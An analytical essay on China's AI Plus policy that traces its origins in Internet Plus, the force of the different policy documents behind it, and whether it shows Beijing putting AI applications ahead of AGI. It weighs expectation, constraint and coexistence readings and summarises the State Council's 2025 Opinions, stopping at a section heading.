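# China's AI Plus initiative: does it show a strategy of application before AGI?

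## What AI Plus is and how Chinese policy documents work

AI Plus (人工智能+, also written "AI+") is the Chinese government's initiative to spread artificial intelligence through the economy, society and government. Premier Li Qiang launched it in March 2024, in his annual report to the legislature. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a full policy document with goals that run to 2035. Xinhua's *China moves forward with its "AI Plus" initiative* (2025), an explainer from the state news agency, describes the aim as the "extensive, in-depth integration of AI across all industries". The State Council's list of uses includes farm drones, factory software, virtual teachers, diagnostic aids for doctors and systems that handle government paperwork.

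AI Plus is primarily a policy for diffusion, the economists' term for the spread of a technology into everyday use by firms, households and public bodies. Much of the international competition over AI is instead about building frontier models, which are general AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Training and running them takes a lot of computing power (compute), most of it from specialised chips. The United States restricts the sale of these chips to China. Some developers keep their models on their own servers, while others publish open-weight models, whose parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone may download and run. China Electronics News (2026) describes Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters, as one of the largest open-weight models in the world.

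Several frontier companies also aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks. Chinese officials use the term 通用人工智能, or "general-purpose AI", which can mean either AGI or AI with many uses. This ambiguity makes it harder to infer Beijing's intentions from its documents.

### From Internet Plus to AI Plus

The "Plus" formula is older than the current enthusiasm for AI. In March 2015 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the State Council's planning ministry, began drafting an "Internet Plus" policy with ten other ministries, according to *NDRC and MIIT Provide Detail for 'Internet Plus' Action Plan*, a notice from USITO, an American technology trade office in Beijing. The State Council approved the text on 24 June. It published the policy, which had 11 key actions, on 4 July, according to USITO's *State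 Council Provides Guidance on the "Internet Plus" Action Plan*.

In its Internet Plus plan, the State Council (2015) wanted the internet to move from consumption into production and to merge with manufacturing, farming, energy and public services. The plan set goals for 2018 and 2025 and listed the ministries responsible for each task, with the lead ministry first. AI was only the eleventh item, as the newsletter Geopolitechs points out. Geopolitechs also gives the examples of delivery platforms such as Meituan, which connected restaurants to the internet, and Didi, which did the same for taxis, without changing the meal or the car. AI Plus is more ambitious because its backers expect AI to change the work itself as well as the matching of buyers and sellers.

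Local governments and companies took up "AI+" long before the central government did. Hope (2025), in *'AI +' Initiatives Multiply After Years of Experimentation*, traces the term back to at least a 2016 plan for AI under Internet Plus. Chinese media were writing about "AI+Education" within weeks of the July 2017 national AI development plan. In 2019, Shanghai opened a pilot zone for AI in research and development, manufacturing, daily life and transport. Beijing's city government proposed an "AI+health" industry and an "AI+government affairs" platform in January 2020, and in 2023 it reversed the term with plans to train people in "X+AI". Hope sees these years of local trials before a national policy as typical of China. Some of the activity was also marketing. Security firms were selling "AI+ security" by the end of 2020, but their use of a fashionable label is weak evidence of a central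 government strategy.

The national initiative began on 5 March 2024. Xinhua's *China to launch AI Plus initiative* (2024) reported it that day in a single sentence, and the premier's text was hardly longer. In the English version, which appears in the Fujian provincial government's *New Initiatives*, the words "launch an AI Plus initiative" come between a promise of more research on big data and AI and a promise to build digital industry clusters.

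A year later the premier reaffirmed the initiative. By then the Chinese company DeepSeek had won worldwide attention for its models. Chen Changsheng, a deputy head of the group that drafted the 2025 government work report, said the aim was to combine China's digital capabilities with its manufacturing strength and vast market, according to China Policy's *government work report reaffirms AI+ initiative*.

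That summer the State Council (2025) issued the detailed policy, its "Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the 'Artificial Intelligence+' Initiative", as Document No. 11 of the year. The Opinions, dated 21 August and published on 26 August, cover six fields, from science to global cooperation, and set targets for 2027 and 2030. In the autumn the Communist Party's Central Committee called for advancing AI Plus "across the board" in its recommendations for the next Five-Year Plan.

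The phrase "deepen and expand" (深化拓展) was first used in December 2025 at the Central Economic Work Conference, the annual meeting where Party and government leaders set economic policy for the coming year, according to the Peking University researchers Huang Zhuo and Zhou Ding in China Electronics News. It appeared again in March 2026 in both the Government Work Report and the 15th Five-Year Plan. Xinhua's *China to create new forms of smart economy* (2026) translates it as "advance and expand" and links it to faster use of smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) and to large-scale commercial application. The work report had now featured AI Plus three years running (China Daily, 2026). The change of verb from "launch" to "deepen and expand" shows that the programme has gained standing, but it gives outsiders little evidence of what leaders think AI will eventually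 be able to do.

### Which documents count, and for whom

Five kinds of document carry the initiative. They differ in rank, in detail and in the people who have to act on them.

| Document | Who issues it | Usual contents | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-Year Plan | The State Council drafts it on the Party's recommendations; the legislature approves it | Goals, indicators, major tasks, policies and projects for five years | Ministries and local governments; it also guides firms and other bodies |
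| Government Work Report | The premier delivers it; the legislature approves it | A review of the past year, then targets and tasks for the new one | The State Council and its ministries; local governments take their cue from it |
| State Council opinions | The State Council | Aims, staged goals and measures in one policy area | Provincial governments and ministries |
| Ministry implementation plan | One or more ministries | Tasks, projects and deadlines for a sector | The ministry's own bodies and its counterpart departments lower down |
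| Local plan | A province, city or county | Local targets, projects and support for firms | Departments of that government |

The Five-Year Plan has the firmest legal footing. On 12 March 2026 the National People's Congress, China's legislature, approved the 15th Plan and adopted a law on how the country makes and carries out such plans. Xinhua's *China adopts law on national development planning* (2026) describes the law as formalising an existing sequence in which the Party recommends, the State Council drafts and the legislature approves. In the final text, given in Wei's *Law on National Development Plans* (2026), Article 26 says ministries and localities must make policies that fit the plan's direction for industry and regional development. Article 27 gives the plan's major tasks and projects priority for central funds, and Article 34 makes progress on the plan an important reference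 in judging how ministries and localities have done their duty.

The plan binds firms more loosely. Under Article 4, it should "guide and regulate" the conduct of "social entities", a wider term than the "business entities" of the first drafts. The consultancy China Policy expects the law to matter a good deal for officials. It argues in *Two Sessions* (2026) that the centre is taking back discretion that ministries and local governments once used to adjust plans. Still, a plan for the whole country cannot cover any one technology in depth. The 15th Five-Year Plan, the *中华人民共和国国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年（2026－2030年）规划纲要*, has 62 chapters, on subjects including housing, pensions, carbon emissions and the armed forces.

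The Government Work Report is shorter and comes out every year. Xinhua's *China releases full text of government work report* (2026) lists the four parts of the 2026 report: a review of 2025, the main tasks of the new five-year period, the year's overall requirements and policy direction, and the year's major tasks. The premier has to fit growth targets, employment, housing and much else into one speech, so a mention of a policy is valuable to the officials in charge of it but seldom comes with instructions.

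State Council opinions can carry instructions, although their title sounds like advice. Party and government rules in force since July 2012 sort official documents into 15 kinds. CECC, a US congressional commission, reprints the Chinese text as *Regulations Regarding Official Document Management Work by Party and Government Institutions*. The rules say that "opinions" put forward views on important problems and ways of handling them. That is milder than "orders", which can announce major compulsory measures, or "notices", which pass on matters that lower bodies have to carry out. But the State Council addressed the 2025 Opinions to every provincial government and every ministry, told all of them to ensure "effective execution and tangible results", and put the NDRC in charge of coordination.

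The United States Studies Centre, a research institute in Sydney, observes that the policy does not specify exactly what regions and institutions must do and lets them adapt it to their own conditions. The public text of Internet Plus, from 2015, assigned each task to named ministries, whereas the Opinions give only the NDRC a named role. Chinese central directives often combine firm commands with deliberately loose language, which gives localities room to experiment.

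Ministries then turn opinions into work for their own sectors. In an early example from 2016, the *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*, translated by CSET, states in its first line that it was written to implement the Internet Plus opinions. AI Plus has followed the same route. In the first week of September 2025, days after the Opinions appeared, the National Energy Administration and the NDRC issued a document on "AI+" energy, and the industry ministry soon announced that it would write plans for manufacturing.

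Under Article 16 of the 2012 rules, however, a ministry may write to its counterpart departments in lower governments but may not give orders to those governments themselves. If a specific measure needs approval from the government above, the ministry can issue it in its own name only after that government agrees. Officials are also limited in what they can demand of businesses. Brookings' *China's central government seeks to rein in regulatory documents* describes a circular that bars governments from creating licensing requirements, penalties or compulsory measures without legal authority. A city that wants its factories to adopt AI can offer them money, cheap compute or public contracts, but without legal authority it cannot fine those that decline.

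Article 36 of the 2026 planning law requires each province to send its draft five-year plan to the State Council's planning department and to align it with the national plan. Under the same article, local governments are to suit their plans to local conditions and bring out local strengths. Local governments also appear to influence national policy, since Shanghai and Beijing were trying the "AI+" formula years before a premier used it.

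These texts have influence beyond their legal force. Hope describes central documents as signals, and expects the Opinions to enable several years of policymaking and investment. Officials who want promotion and founders who want state money have good reason to use the new phrase even if nothing requires it. A large number of "AI+" plans can therefore show that people understand Beijing's priorities without showing that much AI is in use.

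### What a deployment policy can reveal about AGI

Many observers treat AI Plus, China's policy for deploying AI, as proof that Beijing expects its returns from applications and does not expect AGI soon. For that inference to hold, the policy must fit this belief and also be one that Beijing would be less likely to adopt if it believed the opposite.

The likelihood ratio expresses this as a number. It is the probability of a piece of evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true. Suppose a neighbour buys a monthly bus pass, and someone concludes that she doesn't expect to own a car this year. Perhaps 60 in 100 people who expect no car would buy the pass, but 50 in 100 of those who expect a car by the summer might buy it too, to get to work in the meantime. The ratio is 60 to 50, or 1.2, so a person who started from even odds should now think it about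 55% likely that she expects no car. A non-refundable three-year pass would be much stronger evidence. If 20 in 100 of the first group would buy one and only 1 in 100 of the second, the ratio is 20, and the same person should think it about 95% likely.

The origins of AI Plus seem to be weak evidence of a strategy of application before AGI. The State Council ran the same kind of campaign for the internet in 2015, so it would probably have produced a diffusion policy for AI whatever China's leaders thought about AGI. The official justification does not separate the hypotheses well either. According to an official textbook cited by Xinhua, China still has shortcomings in fundamental theory and core technologies, and should use its industrial system, market and range of applications to speed up AI's progress. Leaders might argue this way whether they cared only about applications or saw them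 as a way to reach the frontier.

The significance of leaving out AGI depends on the kind of document. A premier who gives AI a sentence or two would probably not mention AGI even if he expected it within five years. State Council opinions on deployment have more room for it, but officials could reasonably put their plans for frontier research in another text. An omission from the Five-Year Plan is more telling, because the plan must by law contain the country's major strategic tasks. If leaders expected AGI before 2030, they would need a reason to leave it out of the plan, most obviously secrecy.

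## Three readings of the policy and the reasoning behind each

Analysts mostly agree that AI Plus is about deployment, but they disagree about why Beijing chose it. Under the expectation reading, China's leaders put applications first because they expect the benefits to come from them and do not expect AGI soon. Under the constraint reading, they would rather lead in frontier AI but lack the chips and capital. Under the coexistence reading, they want both deployment and AGI, and AI Plus covers only deployment.

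Popular accounts tend to mix these explanations. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026), an article published by the American news site Axios on 24 September, describes China as "obsessed with state control and adoption" and the United States as obsessed with building superior AI faster. According to VandeHei, Americans think the first nation to reach superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) wins everything. VandeHei's claim that China wants AI in 90% of its economy by 2030 overstates the policy, because the State Council's 90% target is for the use of smart devices and AI agents.

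The causes VandeHei gives support different readings of the policy. China's population is ageing, so it has a reason to want automation however many chips it can buy. Its chips are also worse than those of Nvidia, the leading American designer, which might lead it to settle for automation over frontier AI. But VandeHei also thinks the American and Chinese governments both believe that the country with the most powerful AI will win the coming decades. If Xi Jinping believes that, he has a strong motive to pursue frontier AI as well.

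### Expectation: a bet on where the returns are

The expectation reading assumes that Chinese leaders think AI's benefits will come mainly from its use in ordinary industries, and that they think AGI is distant, or at least not worth a national gamble. It also assumes that they have enough freedom of choice for their plans to show what they want and not merely what their resources allow.

China's economic problems make it plausible that its leaders want AI in wide use. Beijing sees diffusion partly as a way to raise productivity while growth slows and the population declines, according to Luong (2026) in *Two Loops*, a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress. The population has shrunk for four years in a row, according to VandeHei, and the number of people over 60 in China is almost as large as the entire US population.

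China also has an enormous manufacturing base where it can use AI. Hao Chen and Meg Rithmire focus on this in an April 2026 working paper, summarised in the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The AI Race Goes Global*. They call China's strategy "diffusion-forward", meaning that it treats AI as an input into production for the factories, robots and logistics networks where the country already has scale. In one of their cases, the city of Liuzhou invested 200 million yuan in the robot maker UBTECH to bring it into local car supply chains. UBTECH's plant there reportedly built its first Walker S2 robot in June 2025 and its thousandth that December.

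These motives strongly suggest that Beijing wants diffusion, but they are weak evidence of its views on AGI. A government with a shrinking workforce would want automation regardless of what it expected from frontier research. It might even want AGI more, since machines that could do most human work would end the labour shortage. The motives also conflict with one another. Youth unemployment is about 19%, and Chen and Rithmire warn that it may worsen as automation displaces workers.

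The claim that leaders discount AGI therefore needs its own evidence. *China's AI Strategy* (Rinehart 2025), an essay of 8 May for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, looked for it in an April study session on AI held by the Politburo, the Party's top policy body. The state broadcaster's headline combined self-reliance with an "application-oriented approach". Xi talked about China's data, complete industrial system, many settings for using AI and vast market. Rinehart also quoted an account of the legislature's 2024 session, at which most delegates considered AGI a distant goal, although some had cheered for an AGI moonshot the year before. A study session is good evidence of what leaders want officials to do next, but much weaker evidence of what they expect AI to be capable of in ten years.

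The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, also from 2025, deals with beliefs more directly. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge and the independent researcher Kristy Loke report that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt AGI is imminent and see current methods as a promising step towards it, but probably not enough to reach it. They also report that top leaders have not made AGI a national target, and that nobody has seen signs of a large state project like the Manhattan Project. This is better evidence than a list of economic motives because it concerns people close to the leadership. But it is second-hand, and the essay predates the Five-Year Plan of March 2026, which includes a line on exploring paths to general-purpose AI.

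A subtler version comes from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, whom Thompson interviewed in September for *How China Thinks About AI* (2026). Sheehan says Xi sees AI as "an across-the-board enabler" for a huge number of industries. In his account, Americans ask whether every safety incident and every solved mathematics problem means AGI is close, while China's political leaders judge new evidence without that conclusion in mind. If Sheehan is right, Beijing is declining to organise its thinking around AGI rather than forecasting a long wait for it, and its leaders could change course quickly if the evidence impressed them.

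The expectation reading does not require Beijing to believe that AGI is far off. An essay in *American Affairs* suggests that Beijing's emphasis on applications may reflect a "sincere and potentially well-founded" view of where AI will bring the largest gains, rather than a decision to settle for less. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin, an executive with 35 years in the technology business, gives an economic reason for this view. He argues that rivals match each other's models within months and prices collapse, so a country gains more from using AI well than from briefly owning the best model. He points out that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. He compares the United States to a hunter chasing a stag (superintelligence) while China collects hares (practical uses). A leader who accepted this argument could expect AGI by 2030 and still put applications first,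 provided he also expected China to copy it soon afterwards.

### Ding's theory of diffusion and national power

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who wrote *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), makes the fullest academic case for putting diffusion first. He studies general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the computer. In an interview with The Wire China, he says these technologies have room for continual improvement, have a wide variety of uses, and reach their full effect only when other technologies change to accommodate them. Electricity gave people lighting early on, but its larger effect on productivity came much later, when factories electrified.

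Ding divides technological change into invention (the breakthrough), innovation (its first practical application) and, last, diffusion. Analysts of international politics often look only at which country innovated first. Ding thinks this is a mistake for general-purpose technologies. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, he explains that one country can hardly monopolize all the innovations in something as basic as electricity, so its rivals soon have access too. Nearly every sector can use such a technology, so the country that spreads it most widely gets the largest rise in productivity, and over decades that growth shifts the balance of power.

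Ding tests the theory on three industrial revolutions. Between 1760 and 1840, Britain pulled ahead by spreading cheap iron and the early machines made from it. Between 1870 and 1914, the United States was far from the scientific frontier, and Britain and Germany had the edge in new chemistry, but American firms were quicker to adopt interchangeable parts, in industries from sewing machines to bicycles. From the 1960s, Japan dominated consumer electronics and key semiconductor components, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. Japan's productivity growth kept pace with America's in sectors that made information technology but fell far behind in sectors that used it intensively. Ding attributes much of the difference between countries to skills, because adoption depends more on a wide pool of ordinary engineers than on a few brilliant ones.

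The theory recommends something like AI Plus, but it supports the expectation reading only weakly, because Ding does not think Chinese leaders share his view. He told The Wire China that they had "learned the wrong lessons" from past industrial revolutions and were preoccupied with making China a world centre of innovation. They were better at meeting their goals for research spending than their goals for education, which matters more for diffusion. The interview accompanied the book's release, before the Opinions of August 2025, so AI Plus may be a late correction.

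Ding also doubts that China is good at diffusion, so his work does not support the claim that China is playing to its strengths. On international indicators of innovation capacity, China ranked around the world's top ten, but its average rank for diffusion capacity was closer to the 40s. By his count, 29 Chinese universities had at least one researcher who had published at an established AI conference, compared with 159 American ones. He argues that government orders can spread high-speed rail, but that small firms adopt a general-purpose technology when it is profitable for them.

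His argument also assumes that no country can keep a foundational technology to itself, which many people who expect AGI soon doubt. Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* describes the prevailing theory in American frontier labs, that AI will get good enough at coding and research to produce its own successor, which will then do the same, faster. If that happened, a country with a small lead in invention might extend it more quickly than others could copy. Iron, machine tools and computers did not do research on their own successors, so their history can't show whether a lead in AI would last. Diffusion theory is a good reason to put applications first for someone who already doubts AGI, but it isn't a reason to doubt AGI.

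### Coexistence: two goals in separate documents

People who favour the coexistence reading accept that AI Plus is about applications but don't think this reveals much about China's approach to AGI. They think Beijing wants both powerful general models and wide use, and that progress on each helps the other. They also think officials pursue the two goals through different documents and institutions, so they don't expect AI Plus to cover both.

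Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* made this case in October 2025, in reply to commentators who had taken the new Opinions as proof that Beijing cared only about applied AI. It traces official interest in AGI back to the national AI plan of 2017, which listed theory for general AI among its research goals. In 2018 Xi told scientists to explore the uncharted frontiers of AI. Beijing's city government backed an institute for general AI in 2020, and other localities followed with their own programmes. In June 2025 the industry ministry told its units to plan general and industry-specific large models together, and two months later the State Council issued the Opinions. The article concludes that frontier breakthroughs and diffusion are "two inseparable pillars", with deployment bringing the Party legitimacy and commercial value and frontier research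 bringing technology that foreigners cannot withhold.

The evidence shows convincingly that Chinese policy has never been about applications alone, but it is weaker proof that AGI is central. The passages that the Jamestown Foundation quotes from the Opinions call for scientific foundation models, "AI-native enterprises" and agents sold as a service, but none mentions AGI. The article also treats the Alibaba chief executive's claim that AGI is a certainty as a sign of what the Party-state believes, but Alibaba sells AI computing and has a commercial reason to say so. Several other pieces of evidence are hard to judge because the meaning of 通用人工智能 is uncertain.

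Rinehart and the Jamestown Foundation also draw opposite conclusions from the same Politburo session. Each can find support in it because Xi called for both advances in basic theory and integration with industry. Leaders who doubted AGI would be about as likely to give that speech as leaders who wanted it, so it provides little evidence for either reading.

In 2026 The Wire China ran an essay that disagrees with the one by Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke. It responded to the release of two strong Chinese models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.2, which had shocked people who thought Chinese labs were not focused on the frontier. The essay blames this misconception on analysts who saw Beijing's focus on deployment and concluded that China was "not AGI-pilled", meaning not convinced that AGI is coming soon. That is a fair correction, since a government's priorities are a poor guide to what private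 companies are building. But strong models are evidence of what the labs want and can do, not of whether Xi expects AGI soon.

Others have noticed the same gap between companies and the state. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that he was "an outlier" in thinking Chinese firms more committed to AGI than most people believe, and noted that DeepSeek and Moonshot both name it as their goal. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled." Qian describes a bottom-up movement in which state-backed labs interpret AI Plus creatively to justify AGI research, and academics write reports on how human-level AI would help manufacturing or public data management. Officials who fund embodied AI, which acts through a robot or other body, probably have the shrinking workforce in mind, while some of the scientists they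 fund are thinking of AGI.

This version of coexistence is easier to believe than a single national plan for AGI, because it requires only that officials tolerate ambiguous proposals. It also makes the evidence harder to interpret, because a project labeled AI Plus may not be about applications.

### How deployment can improve models

The coexistence reading depends on the idea that deployment helps research. Luong gives the most detailed account of how it might, describing a digital loop and a physical one.

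The digital loop starts when Chinese labs publish their model weights and charge little for access. Developers around the world download and adapt the models. Other labs then build on the results, which saves them much of the cost of pre-training, the initial and most expensive stage of making a model. Better models attract more users, and the cycle repeats. By the end of 2025, developers had made more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models. The most downloaded model on the sharing platform Hugging Face late that year was a small program for captioning video, which TikTok's parent ByteDance had adapted from a Qwen model.

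The physical loop runs through factories, warehouses and robots. For a single plant, it would go roughly like this:

1. The factory takes an open-weight model and trains it further on images from its own production line.
2. The model inspects products on local hardware, which does not need the most advanced chips.
3. The inspections generate data about real defects that nobody could have collected from the internet.
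4. Engineers use the data to improve the model.
5. The improved model takes on harder tasks, which generate richer data.

Luong reports that AI trained on data from high-definition cameras improved quality inspection at one Guangdong factory, cut equipment repair rates by 20% and saved more than 1 million yuan ($140,000) a year.

Deployment also brings in money. Popular open models help new companies find customers, staff and investors, and MiniMax raised $619 million when it listed in Hong Kong. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that Moonshot can keep selling subscriptions and access to its models even after other companies begin to host Kimi K3. But Luong notes that Chinese customers are less willing to pay for software, so Beijing subsidises their use of models. Subsidised customers still generate data, but their purchases do not show that the product is worth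 what it costs.

Luong and Graylin disagree about how much of this is government strategy. Luong presents the open ecosystem as central to Beijing's policy design. Graylin calls it an "emergent outcome of commercial competition" in which Alibaba opened its models to sell cloud services and DeepSeek opened its own to attract researchers. If Graylin is right, the digital loop may strengthen Chinese AI without being evidence of what Beijing intended.

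### Whether the loop leads towards AGI

The physical loop can lead to AGI only if what a model learns in one job makes general models better at others. Most factory data seem unlikely to help in this way. Thousands of images of faulty circuit boards will help a model detect such faults, but there is little reason to expect them to improve its reasoning about law or physics. The data also may not reach the developers of general models, since factories have good commercial reasons not to share them. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, complained in April 2025 that China's high-quality data remained "fragmented and scattered".

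Luong also expects small, specialised models to do most of the useful work in manufacturing and logistics, at a fraction of the cost of frontier models. If so, a country could gain most of AI's economic value without ever building AGI. On the expectation reading, Beijing believes something close to this.

Robots are a better candidate. Many Chinese researchers think human-level intelligence requires experience of the physical world, and Qian describes the loop they have in mind. Developers build a "brain" that handles language and images. They add a world model, which predicts how the surroundings will respond to an action. Then they give the system a body, let it act, and train it on the results. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University expects AI to move from conversation with people to agents in virtual worlds, and then to robots in the real world. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, argues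 that existing data, however large, contain only what people have already expressed. Local governments have paid for camps where hundreds of robots practise real tasks and record the results.

If these researchers are right, factories that use robots would also serve as places to do AGI research, but nobody has yet shown that they are right. Qian says that Wu's vision has yet to be realised and that Chinese researchers have not agreed on a single path. Turing Award winner Andrew Yao considers embodied AI crucial but still expects large models to be the foundation. Even supporters of the embodied approach describe a loop that would take far longer to close than the American one.

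Using AI in AI research may be the most direct route from deployment to AGI. MiniMax, which its Chinese peers regard as purely commercial, reported in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its new code. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed lab, feeds records of its agents' work back into training and reports that its system discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. The institute described the project in terms of AI Plus adoption targets. Unlike quality inspection, this use of AI directly affects how quickly general models improve, but it also needs a lot of compute. The physical loop is a dependable way to improve products, but it will lead towards AGI only if the embodied theory is correct or if companies spend their earnings on general research.

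### Constraint: the same documents for a different reason

According to the constraint reading, China would train many more frontier models if it could, but American export controls limit its access to advanced chips and its companies have less to spend. Spreading cheaper AI through the economy is therefore the best use of the hardware it has.

The boldest statement of this view comes from a fictional debate that the newsletter ChinaTalk published in early 2025, between a Believer, who thinks China is racing to AGI, and a Skeptic, who doubts it. When the Skeptic points out that nobody in China is building clusters of 100,000 chips, as American companies are, the Believer replies, "If they had the chips, they'd build the clusters." Analysts tend to treat scarcity as part of the explanation. Chan told Scientific American that Chinese labs talk about their limited compute "all the time". Brookings'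 *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the different path of Chinese developers to both industry constraints and Beijing's policy focus. Luong calls it "an open question" whether China's approach is a real preference or an adaptation to necessity.

Investment figures, like the evidence on chips, show that China would struggle to win a contest of scale. Luong cites estimates that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google made at least $350 billion of AI capital investment in 2025, while China's major cloud providers invested less than $40 billion. These figures cannot show whether Beijing would enter such a contest if it had the means, because investors who doubted AGI would also spend less.

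The expectation and constraint readings predict nearly the same documents. A planner who doubts AGI and one who wants it but cannot get enough chips would both tell ministries and provinces to spread the AI that already exists. Both would also call for self-reliance in semiconductors, because hospitals and factories need chips too. Neither would gain by announcing that applications were a second choice. If both planners were 90% likely to issue the Opinions, the likelihood ratio would be 1, and the document would give no reason to prefer either reading.

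The two planners should act differently once chips are plentiful. The planner who doubts AGI would use them mainly to run models for more factories, offices and clinics. The planner who had been waiting for more chips would put a large part of them into clusters for training frontier models. Graylin reports that Beijing makes companies seek approval to buy Nvidia's H200 chips. That seems to fit the planner who doubts AGI better, but a government that wanted AGI might also accept a delay to protect its own chip makers.

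The chip shortage may also have changed what people believe. Qian suggests that Chinese companies had an incentive to develop theories of AGI in which compute is not decisive and China's factories and robots are an advantage. A view that began as an adjustment to the shortage could by now be sincere. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, written after the World AI Conference in Shanghai, finds that labs have restructured around the shortage, which it calls "a managed condition rather than a crisis". Engineers who have spent years learning to do without large clusters would not necessarily build them as soon as they could, so the test might not give a clear result for several years.

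### Disagreements of fact and of definition

ChinaTalk's debate helps separate the points that better information could settle from those that depend on the meaning of a word. The dispute over chips is factual. The Believer says China lacks chips. The Skeptic cites an estimate that the country added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, but says they sit in small, scattered and often underused data centres. In the Skeptic's view, China is really short of investors who believe in AGI. The count alone does not prove that, since a million weaker chips cannot do the work of a million of Nvidia's best. But good data on where the chips went, how good they were and what they were used for could largely resolve the dispute.

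The Believer and the Skeptic also interpret the funding differently. In January 2025 the Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan of support for AI over five years. The Believer sees this as a sign of commitment and notes that the bank named computing centres as a priority. The Skeptic replies that the money also covers robots, biomanufacturing and new materials, and that state banks avoid risky bets. The bank's accounts would show which interpretation is right.

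Other disagreements would remain even if both sides had all the facts. In the spring of 2023 the Politburo called for the development of 通用人工智能, which the Believer takes to mean AGI and the Skeptic takes to mean AI that can do many tasks. Both agree that Beijing, Anhui and Guangdong have started programmes under that name. The Skeptic finds that the details mostly concern healthcare, government services and urban management, and does not count the programmes as a move towards AGI.

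The answer depends on what counts as believing in AGI. ChinaTalk reserves "AGI-pilled" for people who think AI will probably surpass humans in essentially all cognitive domains within years, and who think this justifies large investments. Wu of Alibaba sets a lower bar and expects AGI to perform more than 80% of human capabilities. Luong uses "general AI" for the Chinese idea of broad capability across fields, with a focus on development goals such as productivity. Someone could expect Wu's AGI by 2030 without being AGI-pilled in ChinaTalk's sense. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a 21 November post on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar distinction when it describes Chinese AI companies as increasingly convinced of AGI but not of superintelligence.

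ChinaTalk awarded the debate to the Skeptic, mainly on government policy. It found no clear evidence that senior policymakers expected AGI soon, no central push and no moonshot project. It cautioned that its verdict applied only to the situation at the time, and said it would reconsider if the government or major investors began to concentrate resources and change their tone. Thompson reports that by September 2026 experts had become less certain that China was not AGI-pilled, partly because of leaked remarks by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, about his devotion to building AGI. Those remarks are stronger evidence about DeepSeek than about the government, which was the main subject of ChinaTalk's verdict.

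### What each reading predicts

Policy texts and local plans do little to distinguish the expectation reading from the constraint reading. The use of new chips should distinguish them best, because the chips must be divided between running today's models and training stronger ones. State research is the best place to look for coexistence, but a small AGI institute would be weak evidence, because a government that thought AGI unlikely might still fund one as insurance. The size of the budget and whether it survives lean years would be stronger evidence.

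| Evidence | Expectation reading | Constraint reading | Coexistence reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| National policy texts | Applications dominate throughout; AGI is absent or remote | Applications dominate for now; frontier goals grow as chip supply improves | AI Plus covers deployment; other texts of similar rank set goals for AGI |
| Leaders' speeches | Growth, industry and public services; little interest in AGI even in private | Similar public themes, with frustration over foreign control of key technologies | Calls for frontier breakthroughs and deployment, often in the same speech |
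| Local plans | Adoption targets; programmes with "general-purpose AI" in the title fund mostly applications | Much the same, until places with ample compute start to back large training clusters | Research centres such as Beijing fund AGI work while other places fund adoption |
| Chip policy | New chips go mainly to running models for users; Beijing will trade speed for other goals | Beijing seeks all the chips it can get and concentrates new supply on frontier training | Frontier labs keep a protected share, even when chips are scarce |
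| State research | Applied models and industrial robots; general research stays small | Cheap routes to AGI while compute is short, then a rapid increase in scale | Large, lasting programmes with AGI as a stated goal, whatever the chip supply |

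## What the 2025 State Council document orders and leaves out

The Opinions of August 2025 are the central text of AI Plus, and analysts who disagree about Beijing's view of AGI quote the same document. It is ten pages long in the English translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The State Council (2025) begins with aims and targets, then gives 17 numbered orders in six fields: science, industry, consumption, livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. Eight supporting tasks follow, including work on models, data and computing power. Most of the passages relevant to frontier AI are in those eight tasks, so reading only the six fields gives a one-sided impression.

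### Seventeen orders in six fields

The State Council puts science first. It wants researchers to build large AI models for science, along with open datasets, to speed up "from zero to one" discoveries, which open new lines of work. It also wants them to combine AI with biomanufacturing, quantum technology and 6G mobile networks. These ambitious orders concern what AI can do for other sciences. The State Council does not name AI research as one of the fields, although many American labs expect to reach AGI by using AI to improve AI.

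The broadest order for industry is to use AI at every stage, from design and pilot testing to production, service and operations. The State Council also hopes for new "AI-native" companies, whose structure and daily operations are based on AI from the start. Farmers are to get AI-driven breeding, drones and robots.

The consumption orders list connected cars, AI phones and computers, robots, smart-home devices and wearables. They also encourage companionship apps as part of a wider market in "cognitive and emotional consumption".

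On livelihoods, the State Council wants AI agents in jobs that are dangerous or hard to fill, and it tells officials to steer resources for innovation towards areas likely to create work. The English translations differ on whether officials should use AI to assess risks to employment, as in CSET's version, or assess the risks that AI itself poses to employment, as in Geopolitechs' *China Releases “AI Plus” Policy*. The second translation fits better because the rest of the sentence is about reducing the harm to jobs. The State Council seems to have expected AI to disrupt the labour market without making most human work unnecessary. This mildly supports the expectation reading, though a government that privately expected most jobs to disappear would be unlikely to say so in a circular to the provinces.

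On governance, the State Council orders the use of AI in bidding for public contracts, to improve both the service and the supervision. It also calls for a public safety system that covers "natural persons, digital humans, and intelligent robots". On global cooperation, it promises to help countries of the Global South build up their AI capabilities and backs the United Nations as the main channel for governing AI.

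Officials could begin carrying out almost all of the 17 orders with the models that existed in 2025. Better models would help, but few of the orders depend on a breakthrough in general capability.

### Targets for 2027, 2030 and 2035

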